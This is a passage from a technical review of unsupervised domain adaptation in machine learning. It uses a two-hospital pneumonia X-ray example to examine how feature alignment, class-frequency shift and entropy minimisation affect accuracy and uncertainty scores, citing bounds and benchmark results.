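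For example, suppose a certain shadow means pneumonia in 80% of adults and 30% of children at both hospitals, and that the rest of the scan shows whether the patient is a child. An encoder that ignores age gives the shadow the same features in both groups. If adults make up 90% of the patients with this shadow at A and 40% at B, the features mean pneumonia with probability

- 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 at A
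- 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.50 at B

Alignment encourages this loss of information. Features that revealed age would have different distributions at the two hospitals, so the encoder can reduce the distance term in the objective by dropping them.

Johansson and colleagues also give an example in which target accuracy depends on what the encoder discards. Each input has two variables, and the label is 1 when the second is positive. The two variables always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. The encoder can keep only one variable. Each is uniform on (−1, 1) in both domains, so keeping either one gives perfect alignment.

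| Variable kept | Rule that fits the source | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Answer 1 if z < 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | Answer 1 if z > 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The paper prints the rule z > 0 for both variables, but the first variable needs the opposite sign to fit the source.) Both choices fit the labelled source data and unlabelled target data equally well, so no algorithm can find the right one without further assumptions, even though a perfectly aligned and perfectly accurate encoder exists.

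Cai and colleagues' test on satellite photographs fits this account, since most of their aligned network's drop in accuracy came from a change in how labels relate to features. Johansson and colleagues suggest that training the encoder so that another network can reconstruct the input from its features could limit the loss of information. However, a fully invertible encoder cannot make the two domains overlap any more than the original inputs do.

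### Different class frequencies

Alignment conflicts with accuracy when the hospitals have different shares of pneumonia. Suppose the true share is 0.5 at A and 0.9 at B, and the features have exactly the same distribution at both. The predictor uses only the features, so it must predict pneumonia at the same rate r at both hospitals.

At either hospital, the gap between r and the true share equals the rate of false positives minus the rate of false negatives. Its size can't exceed the two rates added together, and that sum is the error rate. Therefore:

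error at A ≥ |r − 0.5|

error at B ≥ |r − 0.9|

For any value of r, its distances from 0.5 and 0.9 add up to at least 0.4, so the two errors also add up to at least 0.4. A model that makes no mistakes at A has r = 0.5 and is wrong on at least 40% of B's scans.

The limit is looser if the alignment is imperfect. Suppose the two feature distributions differ by a total variation distance of t, meaning that the probabilities they give to any set of features differ by at most t. The rates of "pneumonia" answers can then also differ by up to t, so the errors must add up to at least 0.4 − t, a minimum that rises as the alignment gets closer.

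Zhao and colleagues proved a more general bound. It uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, d_JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap:

error at A + error at B ≥ ½ × (d_JS between label distributions − d_JS between feature distributions)²

The bound applies when the label distributions are at least as far apart as the feature distributions. For shares of 0.5 and 0.9 with perfect alignment, it gives a minimum of only 0.07, compared with 0.4 from the direct argument. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be loose. In the interval example, each class makes up half of each domain, so the bound is 0 although the errors add up to 1. The bound still holds when each domain has its own encoder. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extended it to any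 number of classes and to conditional domain-adversarial networks, in which the discriminator receives the model's predictions combined with the features.

Real collections of X-rays can differ this much. In *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) adapted models from a source collection in which 23% of scans show pneumonia to a target collection of children's X-rays in which 73% do. With perfect alignment, the error rates on the source and target would have to add up to at least 50%. Their best model, chosen using target labels, reached a balanced accuracy of 89.7% on the target. This implies an ordinary error rate of at most 15% on the target, so a perfectly aligned model would have had an error rate of at least 35% on the source. More plausibly, the best model's features were not fully aligned, and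 some of the algorithms they compared do not try to match feature distributions at all.

Zhao and colleagues tested their theory by training domain-adversarial networks on three collections of digit images, MNIST, USPS and SVHN, in which the ten digits occur with different frequencies. In all four transfers, target accuracy rose rapidly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. This matches the theory's prediction, but other effects of long training could also explain it. A further test is more convincing because they changed the digit frequencies deliberately. They removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from the MNIST source, and in another version they used only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the source's zeros. The decline in target accuracy became more pronounced.

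### Incomplete alignment in practice

In practice, aligned features usually still differ between domains, and the engineers may not see the differences. CORAL measures only differences in covariance, and a discriminator misses any difference that its family of functions can't express. Zhao and colleagues give the extreme example of a family containing only the two constant functions, for which the divergence between any two distributions is zero. With a family of all possible functions, the divergence becomes the total variation distance and is zero only for identical distributions. An ordinary discriminator's family falls between these two extremes.

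Small samples make the measured distance less reliable. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee for the divergence allows an estimation error of 6√(ln(4/q) / 2n), where n is the number of scans from each hospital and q is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For q = 0.05, this error is 0.28 with 1,000 scans per hospital and 0.03 with 100,000. Another term grows with the complexity of the discriminator's family, so a stronger discriminator needs more data. These are worst-case figures and the actual error is usually smaller, but a distance near zero on a few hundred scans is still weak evidence of alignment.

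The distance can also be small when some inputs occur only in the target. Johansson and colleagues compare two pairs of distributions. In the first pair, the source covers every input that occurs in the target, while in the second, part of the target lies outside the source. MMD is smaller for the second pair, although only the first allows reliable learning from source labels. They propose a measure that counts only the places where the target is common and the source is rare, which is 0 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second.

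Alignment may do more harm than good if the source already covers the target. Johansson and colleagues used MNIST as both source and target, and removed more and more of the ten digits from the target. Ordinary training on the source should do well here, because every kind of target image also occurs in the source. The domain-adversarial network got steadily worse as they removed digits. They repeated the test with MNIST-M as the target, which superimposes the digits on random photographs. Alignment helped when few digits were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than training on the source alone.

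Johansson and colleagues then kept the aligned encoder and retrained only the predictor, using target labels. The retrained predictor did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels. The features therefore still contained the information needed to recognise the digits, and the main problem in this experiment was that the predictor trained on the source didn't fit the target's features. If the same were true for the two hospitals, they could retrain only the predictor, which takes fewer labelled scans than training a whole network.

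Another problem is that choosing a model is hard without labels from B. When Xiong and colleagues picked the model with the lowest estimated source error, its balanced accuracy on the children's X-rays was 14.4 percentage points below the best available model's.

### Conditions under which alignment works

Alignment suits problems where some encoder keeps the label information and drops only what distinguishes the domains. The digits on photographs seem to be such a case. Johansson and colleagues cite earlier results of over 55% accuracy from training on plain digits alone, over 80% with unlabelled target images as well, and over 95% with target labels. A suitable encoder evidently exists for this problem, but training may not find it.

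Tachet des Combes and colleagues propose a goal that avoids the conflict over class frequencies. They call it *generalized label shift*: within each class, the features have the same distribution in both domains. Pneumonia scans from A and B should look alike to the predictor, and so should healthy scans, but the hospitals may have them in different proportions. If an encoder achieves this, then for any predictor

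error at A + error at B ≤ 2 × (highest error rate on any one class at A)

The engineers can measure the right-hand side. If the model misses 3% of A's pneumonia cases and misclassifies 2% of A's healthy scans, the two overall errors add up to at most 6%.

They can't match the classes directly, since they don't know which of B's scans show pneumonia. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead reweight A's scans to have B's class frequencies, and then align the features. The weights come from the model's own predictions. Suppose the model answers "pneumonia" for 90% of A's pneumonia scans, 20% of A's healthy scans and 83% of all B's scans. Under generalized label shift, the first two rates also apply at B, so the share q of pneumonia there satisfies

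0.9q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.83

and q is 0.9. If half of A's scans show pneumonia, each pneumonia scan gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and each healthy scan a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2.

This reasoning is partly circular, because the estimate of q assumes the condition that the alignment is meant to create. Tachet des Combes and colleagues proved that reweighted alignment creates this condition if each class occupies its own region of the feature space and that region is the same in both domains. Checking whether the classes are arranged this way requires target labels. In the interval example, both classes are equally common in both domains, so the weights are all 1 and the reweighted features match perfectly, but the labels are still reversed.

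Bouvier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from another bound on target error. One of its terms measures how far apart the feature distributions are, and another measures whether features and labels are related in the same way in both domains. Without weights, both terms can be zero only if the class frequencies are equal, but with suitable weights it is enough that each feature value goes with the same labels in both domains. The second term requires target labels, so they substituted the model's predicted labels. When they strongly changed the class frequencies in the source, their method continued to perform well, while methods based on plain alignment deteriorated considerably. But predicted labels can be systematically wrong, and in the interval example they would all be wrong.

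The right property to align depends on how the data arose. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) assume that the input is partly affected by irrelevant factors, such as lighting, whose association with the label varies between domains. They find three possible causal structures, and in each one a different property of the rest of the input stays stable across domains.

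| Example | What stays the same across domains |
|---|---|
| A retinal photograph, which both the eye disease and the lighting in the clinic affect | Features within each class |
| Medical tests that reflect both causes and effects of a disease | Label given the features |
| The text of a product review and whether readers found it helpful | Distribution of the features |

Ordinary alignment matches the distribution of the features, so it fits the third structure. For X-rays with labels from laboratory tests, the first structure is more natural, and aligning within each class would be better. Behnam and Wang warn that the wrong choice discards useful information, which applies here. They propose a method that learns the structure from the data by finding which kind of stability an encoder can achieve while still predicting well. But it needs labels from at least two domains that differ in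 suitable ways, so engineers with labels only from A cannot use it.

A few labels from B could settle some of these questions. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, studied linear regression with plenty of labelled source data and a small labelled target sample. Partial knowledge of the causes gives the analyst several sets of features whose relation to the outcome might be stable, and the target sample helps to choose among them. They proved that the number of target labels needed is roughly inversely proportional to the gap in target error between the best set and the others, and that no algorithm can do much better. Causal knowledge therefore helps most when the shift is large, because the wrong sets then perform clearly worse.

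Kostin and colleagues also note that in realistic benchmarks, ordinary training on source data often beats methods that rely on stable features. They explain that the source data often don't reveal which features are stable, and that the stable features may predict the outcome only weakly.

### Benchmarks in which class frequencies change

*RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of adaptation under changing class frequencies. It compares 13 methods on 560 pairs of source and target, built from 14 collections of images, text and tables. The inputs within each class already differed between source and target. Garg and colleagues then changed the target's class frequencies to varying degrees and left the source unchanged.

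When the frequencies changed little or not at all, adaptation often did better than training on the source alone. When they changed severely, every popular method except Noisy Student did worse than source-only training. Noisy Student trains on the model's own predicted labels for the target and does not align features. Other methods based on predicted labels also failed, so the problem was not limited to alignment.

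Garg and colleagues found that two simple corrections, used together, often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when class frequencies differed greatly between source and target, and changed it by less than 0.5 points when the frequencies were the same. The first correction balances the classes during training, both in the source and, using predicted labels, in the target. The second estimates the target's class frequencies after training and adjusts the final predictions to match.

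With both corrections, the best method for tabular data was a conditional form of domain-adversarial alignment. The best method for images was one based on predicted labels, and the best for text was source-only training with adjusted predictions. Garg and colleagues also tested Tachet des Combes and colleagues' reweighted alignment. It did better than ordinary alignment, but under severe changes it often did worse than source-only training, and the two simple corrections helped more. Reweighting is sound in theory when its assumptions hold, so these results suggest that the assumptions often fail in practice or that the weights are hard to estimate.

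Test data can also lack information that the training data contain. In the benchmark *MASH-Bench*, Sharma and Sharma (2026) trained models on three databases of mass shootings in the United States to classify incidents by severity, then tested them on a fourth. The fourth database lacked five of the features, including the attacker's age and the type of place. The most severe class also made up less than 0.2% of its incidents, compared with between 2% and 36% in the first three, depending on the database and the definition.

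Without adaptation, the models found on average 20% of the most severe incidents in the fourth database. Domain-adversarial training raised this share by 28 percentage points, but nearly all of its alarms were still false. With CORAL or reweighted source data, the models found none of these incidents. Correcting the predictions with the true class frequencies did not help. When Sharma and Sharma hid the same five features in the first three databases, the models stopped finding severe incidents there too, which suggests missing information was a major cause of the failure. The exact percentages mean little because the fourth database contained only 2 or 11 incidents of the most severe class, depending on the definition.

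## What does alignment do to an uncertainty score in principle?

If an uncertainty score depends only on the aligned features, and these have exactly the same distribution at both hospitals, the score flags the same share of scans at each, even if the model makes many more mistakes at B. No score can detect pure concept shift, because the inputs don't change. Alignment creates the same problem for a visible change, such as a scanner that produces darker images, because it removes the change from the features the score uses.

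### Perfect alignment gives an AUROC of 0.5

The argument has four steps.

1. The score is a function u(z) of the features z = g(x).
2. Under perfect alignment, any set of feature values is equally probable at A and at B.
3. The feature values with a score above some threshold t form such a set. The same share of scans therefore exceeds t at both hospitals, whatever t is.
4. If someone draws one scan at random from each hospital, the two scores come from the same distribution, so either scan is equally likely to have the higher score. With ties counted as half, the AUROC for telling B's scans from A's is exactly 0.5.

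The argument depends on which parts of the model u uses, not on its formula or how well the engineers trained it, so a better score that uses the same parts would not help.

| Score | Does the result apply? |
|---|---|
| Top probability, entropy, predicted variance or evidential output | Yes |
| Distance from z to the training features | Yes |
| Dropout in the predictor only | Yes |
| Ensemble of predictors that share one aligned encoder | Yes |
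| Dropout inside the encoder | Not necessarily, since each pass gives different features |
| Ensemble whose members have separate encoders | Not necessarily |
| Any score computed from the scan itself or from an unaligned layer | No |

The result limits how many errors the score can catch. In the earlier example, where half of A's scans and 90% of B's show pneumonia, a perfectly aligned model that makes no mistakes at A is wrong on at least 40% of B's scans. A threshold that flags 5% of A's scans also flags 5% of B's, so it catches at most one in eight of the errors at B, even if every flagged scan is an error. The score can still help rank B's scans by how likely the model is to be wrong. For example, faint shadows at B may get higher scores than clear ones, and the model may be wrong about them more often.

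*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026), a paper on models that rank stocks, proves the matching theorem for pure concept shift. The theorem covers any statistic of a whole batch of scores, such as the average or the spread. The paper also tests the theorem on photographs. Combining the scores of 10,000 images detected image corruption with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, the AUROC was necessarily exactly 0.5 because the images were identical.

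On real stock data, combined uncertainty scores identified the model's bad days with an AUROC of only about 0.55. An index based mainly on how well the model's earlier rankings had performed reached 0.72. The equivalent at hospital B would be comparing the model's answers with confirmed diagnoses as they come in.

### Imperfect alignment limits the AUROC

In practice, alignment is approximate. If the feature distributions of hospitals A and B differ by a total variation distance of d, the chance that a scan's uncertainty score exceeds a given threshold differs by at most d between the hospitals. A threshold that flags a share f of A's scans can therefore flag at most a share f + d of B's.

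This also limits the AUROC, which is the area under the curve that plots the share flagged at B against the share flagged at A. The curve can't rise above the line f + d. The part of the unit square above that line is a triangle with two sides of length 1 − d, so

AUROC ≤ 1 − (1 − d)²/2 = 1/2 + d − d²/2

| Distance d between the features | Highest possible AUROC | Most of B's scans a threshold can flag if it flags 5% of A's |
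|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 0.755 | 35% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 55% |

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses the same formula for the best possible detector of machine-written text. The formula gives an upper limit, and a particular score may do much worse. Entropy, for example, ignores any difference between the features that doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

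A difference between A's and B's scores that is hard to detect from one scan can be obvious in a large batch. If 5% of A's scans and 15% of B's exceed a threshold, one high score is weak evidence that the scan came from B. But a batch of 1,000 scans would contain about 50 high scores at A and about 150 at B, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Monitoring batches is therefore a more sensitive test of whether alignment is complete than checking single scans, although it doesn't identify which scans the model gets wrong.

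Sanderink points out that inputs can have exactly the same distribution one at a time and still differ in how they vary together. If B's scans arrive in runs from the same patient and A's don't, the scores within a batch at B will tend to rise and fall together, so the batch averages will vary more than at A. The monitor would then be detecting how the hospital schedules its scans, which has no bearing on whether the diagnoses are right.

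### What a difference in uncertainty shows

The engineers can also use the bound in reverse. If 30% of B's scans and 5% of A's exceed the same threshold, the feature distributions must differ by at least 0.25. They can get a similar lower limit from the AUROC:

d ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC))

An AUROC of 0.68 would mean that d is at least 0.2. Higher uncertainty at B is therefore a sign of incomplete alignment. But equal uncertainty doesn't show that the features are aligned, because they may differ in ways the score doesn't measure. It also doesn't show that the same features go with the same diagnoses at both hospitals.

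The comparison needs scans from A that the engineers did not use for training. A network usually gives its own training examples unusually low uncertainty because it has already fitted their labels. Suppose 1% of A's training scans exceed the threshold, along with 5% of new scans from A and 5% of new scans from B. Comparing B's scans with A's training scans would show a gap of 4 percentage points, even though new scans from the two hospitals exceed the threshold equally often. B's scans should also be new, since the alignment may fit the unlabelled scans used in training better than later ones.

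With 200 new scans from each hospital, sampling error gives a measured difference of 25 points a 95% interval of about 18 to 32 points. The engineers should choose the threshold before measuring the difference, because the largest difference found across many thresholds tends to exaggerate the real one.

Incomplete alignment can be harmless. When the hospitals have different shares of pneumonia, an accurate model's features must differ between them, and its average entropy may differ too. Engineers who use reweighted alignment can account for this by giving A's new scans the same class weights as in training. If the reweighted features match exactly, the AUROC against the reweighted scans is again 0.5.

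### Scores that use other information

The simplest way around this result is to compute the score from something alignment has not changed. The engineers could measure how unusual a scan's pixels are, or compute the score from an earlier layer of the network or from a separate network trained only on A. Such a score can rise for B's darker images even when the aligned features are identical. But it may flag nearly every scan at B, including those the aligned model classifies correctly, so it is better suited to detecting that the scanner has changed than to choosing which scans a radiologist should recheck.

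An ensemble of separately aligned networks can also be an exception to the result. Each member's features have the same distribution at both hospitals, so each member's own entropy has an AUROC of 0.5. But disagreement between members depends on how their features combine for the same scan. Alignment doesn't control this, so disagreement can still differ between the hospitals.

In the interval example of Zhao and colleagues, suppose one member uses their encoder, which reverses the target labels, and another uses the alternative, which sends a target input x to 2 − x. Both members encode source inputs the same way and predict 1 if the encoded value z is greater than 1/2.

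| Input | Domain | True label | First network: feature and answer | Second network: feature and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | Source | 0 | 0.25, answers 0 | 0.25, answers 0 |
| −0.25 | Source | 1 | 0.75, answers 1 | 0.75, answers 1 |
| 1.25 | Target | 1 | 0.25, answers 0 | 0.75, answers 1 |
| 1.75 | Target | 0 | 0.75, answers 1 | 0.25, answers 0 |

The networks agree on every source input and disagree on every target input except the boundary point x = 1.5. Their disagreement therefore separates the domains with an AUROC of 1, although neither network's own uncertainty scores above 0.5. The second network is the correct one, but neither the disagreement nor unlabelled data can show this. Averaging their answers would give a probability of 0.5 for every target input, which flags the uncertainty but doesn't help classify the input.

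An ensemble gives this warning only if its members learn different encoders. If all of them learned the first encoder, they would agree and be wrong about every target input. This could happen in practice because networks with the same design and training objective may find similar solutions. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted several copies of a network to unlabelled test images. They observed that independently adapted copies tended to follow similar paths, so they added penalties that push the copies apart, including one that encourages them to respond to different aspects of an image.

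Aligning all the members' features together would remove the warning again. In the interval example, the two features are always equal on the source and always add up to 1 on the target. A discriminator that received both would easily tell the domains apart, and training against it would force the encoders to change. Engineers who want to use disagreement as a warning should therefore align each member separately.

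### Training the model to be less uncertain

Some adaptation methods lower target uncertainty directly. The most common is entropy minimisation, which adds the average entropy of the target predictions to the training loss. It needs no labels, and it pushes each prediction towards the class that already has the highest probability. Raising a scan's pneumonia probability from 0.7 to 0.95 cuts the entropy from 0.61 to 0.20, and lowering it from 0.3 to 0.05 cuts the entropy by the same amount. Neither reduction depends on whether the patient has pneumonia.

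Shamsi and colleagues use the symmetry of entropy to show that it can't identify the right model. With two classes, a probability p has the same entropy as 1 − p, so two models can give opposite confident answers on any group of scans and have the same entropy. With more classes, swapping the probabilities between classes also leaves the entropy unchanged.

They also showed the problem in practice by adapting a network to blurred photographs five times with DeYO, an entropy-based method, changing only the random seed.

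| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The runs had nearly identical entropies, but their accuracies differed by up to 12 percentage points. The run with the lowest entropy was the fourth most accurate. DeYO adapted to one image at a time here, an especially unstable setting, so the differences may be smaller with larger batches.

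Many of these methods work at test time, updating the model on unlabelled inputs while it is in use. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), Tent updates only the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's features. Minimising entropy can make a model collapse to one answer, because a model that confidently calls every scan "pneumonia" makes predictions with almost no entropy. Another method, SHOT, guards against this by also maximising the entropy of the average prediction over a batch, which encourages the model to use all the classes. This term is largest when the average prediction is spread evenly across the classes, so at a hospital where 90% of scans show pneumonia, it could push the model to predict pneumonia too rarely.

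Lee and Lee (2022) minimise a different kind of uncertainty in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Based on the Predictive Uncertainty of Models*. They use Monte Carlo dropout to measure the spread of the predictions for each target image, and train the encoder to reduce this spread while keeping the source error low. The predictor trains only on the source labels. They reason that a large spread means an image's features lie outside the source distribution, so reducing the spread should bring the features back inside.

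Lee and Lee connect this to the divergence in the Ben-David bound, which depends on how much two classifiers can disagree on each domain. Classifiers that fit the source well should rarely disagree there, so they measure only disagreement on the target. They also replace the largest disagreement between any two classifiers with the average disagreement among those that dropout produces, which is proportional to the variance of the predictions. They acknowledge that after this replacement, the upper bound on the target error is no longer guaranteed. In the interval example, a predictor whose dropout versions all agree has no spread but is still wrong about every target input.

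### When lower uncertainty goes with higher accuracy

The main argument for these methods relies on the *cluster assumption*, which holds that examples of the same class form dense groups and that the boundary between classes should run through the sparse regions between groups. If the boundary cuts through a group, many predictions near the boundary are uncertain. Lowering the entropy of those predictions pushes the boundary out of the group.

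Suppose the model uses a single feature. At A, healthy scans cluster around −2 and pneumonia scans around 2, with the boundary at 0.

- **A small shift.** At B, both clusters move up by 1.5, so healthy scans lie around −0.5. The boundary cuts through their edge, but most are still on the correct side. Minimising entropy moves the boundary up into the gap between the clusters and corrects the errors.
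- **A large shift.** Both clusters move up by 3, so healthy scans lie around 1 and the model calls most of them pneumonia. Minimising entropy now tends to move the boundary further down, away from them. The model becomes more confident and remains wrong.

The method therefore works best when the model starts out mostly right. In *Feature Alignment by Uncertainty and Self-Training for Source-Free Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Lee and Lee (2022) keep the source predictor fixed and train the encoder on target images to lower entropy and dropout spread, among other goals. They acknowledge that the source model may be confidently wrong about some target images, but expect it to perform reasonably well on most of them in realistic problems.

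Shamsi and colleagues' results fit this condition well. They used Tent to adapt a ten-class classifier of small photographs to 12 kinds of severe corruption. Tent raised accuracy on all six kinds where the original network's accuracy was above 43%, and lowered it on all six where it was below 37%.

| Corruption | Accuracy before | Accuracy after Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 77.0% | 92.0% |
| Pixelation | 56.3% | 80.2% |
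| Saturation | 43.2% | 75.9% |
| Shot noise | 36.7% | 16.0% |
| JPEG compression | 28.9% | 18.5% |
| Gaussian noise | 25.2% | 13.5% |

With Gaussian noise, the adapted network did little better than guessing, which would be right 10% of the time. The division was less clear on a similar dataset with 100 classes, so starting accuracy is probably not the only factor. On the ten-class images, averaging several adapted copies gave a mean accuracy of 78.9% over all 12 corruptions, compared with 49.8% for Tent.

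### Matching the target's uncertainty to the source's

Other methods train the model to have the same pattern of uncertainty in both domains. In *Adversarial Alignment of Class Prediction Uncertainties for Domain Adaptation*, Manders, van Laarhoven and Marchiori (2018) gave a domain discriminator the predicted class probabilities instead of the features. The classifier was trained to label source inputs correctly while making its probabilities on the two domains indistinguishable. If this succeeds completely, entropy and every other score computed from those probabilities have an AUROC of 0.5 for separating the domains, even if the features still differ.

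Alignment can improve accuracy considerably. Manders and colleagues raised accuracy from 76.5% to 89.9% when adapting a classifier from shop photographs to webcam pictures of office objects. Their method assumes that each class is equally common in both domains, because otherwise even a perfect classifier's predictions would reveal the domain. They correct for unequal frequencies with weights based on predicted labels, but note that these weights are not guaranteed to improve during training.

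In *Towards Robust Uncertainty-Aware Speaker Modeling*, Li, Xiao and Lee (2026) instead adjust only the part of a speaker recognition model that estimates uncertainty. They fit a bell curve to the uncertainty estimates for the source recordings, then penalise target estimates that are unlikely under this curve. This brought the source and target distributions closer but did not fully match them, and larger updates gave smaller gains.

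The effect on recognition was mixed. When the model used its uncertainty estimates to compare voices, a detection cost that heavily penalises false acceptances fell from 0.624 to 0.526. But the equal error rate, which is the error rate when false acceptances and false rejections are equally common, rose from 10.6% to 11.7%. Matching the distributions could also remove correct warnings. If the target recordings are noisier, their uncertainty should be higher, and training the model to make it look like the source's would hide that difference.

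### Training features to deceive a shift detector

*Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) explicitly aims to conceal shift. The method needs no target data. It assumes that conditions changed somewhat during collection of the training data, and it trains the encoder to hide these changes from a detector that receives the features in their original order.

The detector measures the distance from each new feature vector to its nearest neighbour among the earlier ones. It ranks this distance among the others and converts the rank into a number between 0 and 1. Without a shift, these numbers are evenly spread. The detector places imaginary bets against an even spread, so its winnings tend to grow when the data change. If it raises an alarm when its winnings reach 100 times the starting stake, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. The training loss penalises both task errors and large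 winnings.

In principle, features that hide irrelevant changes should keep working when those changes get larger. Majumdar tested this idea on coloured images of digits. The colour matched the label 90% of the time in the first half of the training data, 60% in the second half and only 10% in the test data. An ordinary network relied on colour and did badly on the test data. The network trained to fool the detector learned to ignore colour and did about as well as a method that was told when the change occurred.

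In another test, a simulated robot learned to place blocks in a bowl while the colours of the table and bowl varied. The detector responded strongly to the raw images and to an ordinary network's features, but not to features trained to prevent it from detecting the shift. The colours were still changing, so the lack of an alarm showed only that the training had worked. Majumdar notes that a different detector might still pick up the shift, and that the method may fail if the test data change in a way the training data did not. For example, features that stay the same when blue and green vary may still change when red does.

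### Why a trained score is weaker evidence

A low uncertainty score is evidence that a prediction is correct if low scores are more common among correct predictions than among wrong ones. Training the model to lower its uncertainty can weaken that evidence. Suppose the model is right on 80% of B's scans and gives low scores to 90% of its correct predictions and 30% of its wrong ones. A prediction with a low score is then right about 92% of the time. If entropy minimisation raises those shares to 99% and 90% without changing any predictions, a prediction with a low score is right only about 81% of the time, barely above the model's overall accuracy of 80%.

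The damage depends on how the scores change. If training made every prediction more confident but kept them in the same order, the score would rank errors as well as before, and a stricter threshold could make it useful again. Training may also correct some errors, which would justify part of the extra confidence. But the entropy objective doesn't distinguish justified from unjustified confidence, and *MIRA* (2026), a paper on test-time adaptation, points out that it can reinforce wrong predictions.

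The available measurements suggest that this happens in practice. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) reports that Tent tripled the calibration error on images with Gaussian noise, and that the error kept rising as the updates continued. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (2026) studied models that classify images by comparing them with text descriptions. Among the predictions whose entropy fell during adaptation, those with the largest drops had the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy.

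*Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* proposes using each input's uncertainty before adaptation as a reference for correcting predictions that have become more confident. The hospitals could similarly keep the original model and compare its scores with the adapted model's. A large fall in uncertainty on a scan would show that the prediction's confidence came mostly from adaptation and not from A's labels, though it would not prove that the new answer is wrong.

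## Does uncertainty rise for target inputs in aligned models?

Uncertainty rises for target inputs in some aligned models but not in others. An aligned classifier of office photographs had much higher uncertainty on target images than on source images, while an aligned network that measures gravitational lenses had about the same uncertainty on both. One argument is that perfect alignment removes the difference between source and target inputs from any score computed from the features. Both results fit this argument because real alignment is imperfect. The two studies measured different kinds of uncertainty and chose different source inputs for comparison.

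### Uncertainty without alignment

Tests on unaligned models give a baseline. One such test, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* by Ovadia and colleagues (2019), compared ways of estimating uncertainty on shifted data. *Mitigating Uncertainty of Classifier for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* by Kumar, Kurmi and colleagues (2021) cites its finding that Monte Carlo dropout was better calibrated under shift than temperature scaling. *Uncertainty-Guided Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Regression* by Nejjar, Frusque and colleagues (2024) cites it as finding that ensembles are generally superior. These findings rank the methods but don't show that any of them reliably gives shifted inputs higher uncertainty. Nguyen and colleagues' 2026 alarms on tabular data caught most harmful shifts but also flagged many harmless ones, which suggests that the evidence is still mixed.

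*Uncertainty Awareness on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Time Series Data* (Liu, Zhong et al., 2025) tested classifiers on five collections of sensor data: three of people's movements, one of brain signals during sleep and one of machine vibrations. In most of them, each person is a separate domain, so a model trained on one person has to classify another's activities. The evidential uncertainty score was computed from the amount of evidence the network assigns to the classes. In the paper's plot, target inputs had higher uncertainty than source inputs. The caption describes a model without domain adaptation, so the result belongs with the baseline, although Liu and colleagues take it as a sign that shift remains after alignment.

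The unaligned models were also more uncertain where they performed worse. Liu and colleagues drew ten source–target pairs from each collection, repeated the test 30 times, and found that uncertainty fell roughly linearly as the F1 score rose. F1 combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. Activities with a low F1 also had higher average uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates from Monte Carlo dropout followed F1 less closely.

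These are averages over whole transfers or whole classes. A model could assign higher uncertainty to every "upstairs" recording than to every "sitting" one and still assign the same uncertainty to its right and wrong "upstairs" answers. Liu and colleagues also used some target labels to choose the weight of the evidential loss, which isn't possible when no such labels are available.

A shift can change a model's uncertainty without simply raising it. Nejjar and colleagues trained a network to estimate a battery's charge level from its voltage, current and temperature, using data from batteries at −20 °C, and tested it on data from warmer ones. The distribution of the network's evidential uncertainty changed as the temperature gap grew, and they conclude that uncertainty can measure the size of a shift.

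The distributions of the uncertainties and the predictions also became narrower. Nejjar and colleagues attribute this to feature collapse, in which the encoder maps the whole target domain into a small region of the source's feature space. Very different batteries then get similar predictions and uncertainties. Such uncertainty scores may help detect the shift as a whole but be less useful for identifying the worst predictions.

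In the gravitational lens network of Agarwal and colleagues, uncertainty hardly rose on target images. Without alignment, it averaged 0.0243 arcseconds on nearly noiseless source images and 0.0253 on noisy target images, a rise of 4%. The average error on target images was 0.0818, more than three times the average uncertainty. Yet the features of source and target images did not overlap in a two-dimensional map, so the encoder had kept enough information to tell them apart.

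The likely reason is the type of score. The network learned to predict variance from labelled source images, which had too little noise for it to learn that noise makes a lens harder to measure.

### A large gap after adversarial alignment

Kumar and colleagues found that uncertainty was much higher for target inputs than for source inputs after alignment. They used Office-31, which has 4,652 pictures of office objects in 31 classes and three domains (Amazon, Webcam and DSLR). They aligned the features with a domain discriminator in four transfers between these domains and measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout. In the transfer from Amazon to DSLR, source uncertainty was almost zero.

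Some of the uncertainty on target images was warranted. An ordinary domain-adversarial network with the same architecture classified only 62% of target images correctly on average across the four transfers, up from 55% without adaptation.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret because Kumar and colleagues probably measured source uncertainty on images the network had trained on. The classification loss covers all the labelled source images, and they describe no held-out set. Uncertainty near zero is normal for images whose labels a network has already learned. New Amazon images might have had higher uncertainty, which would have narrowed the gap.

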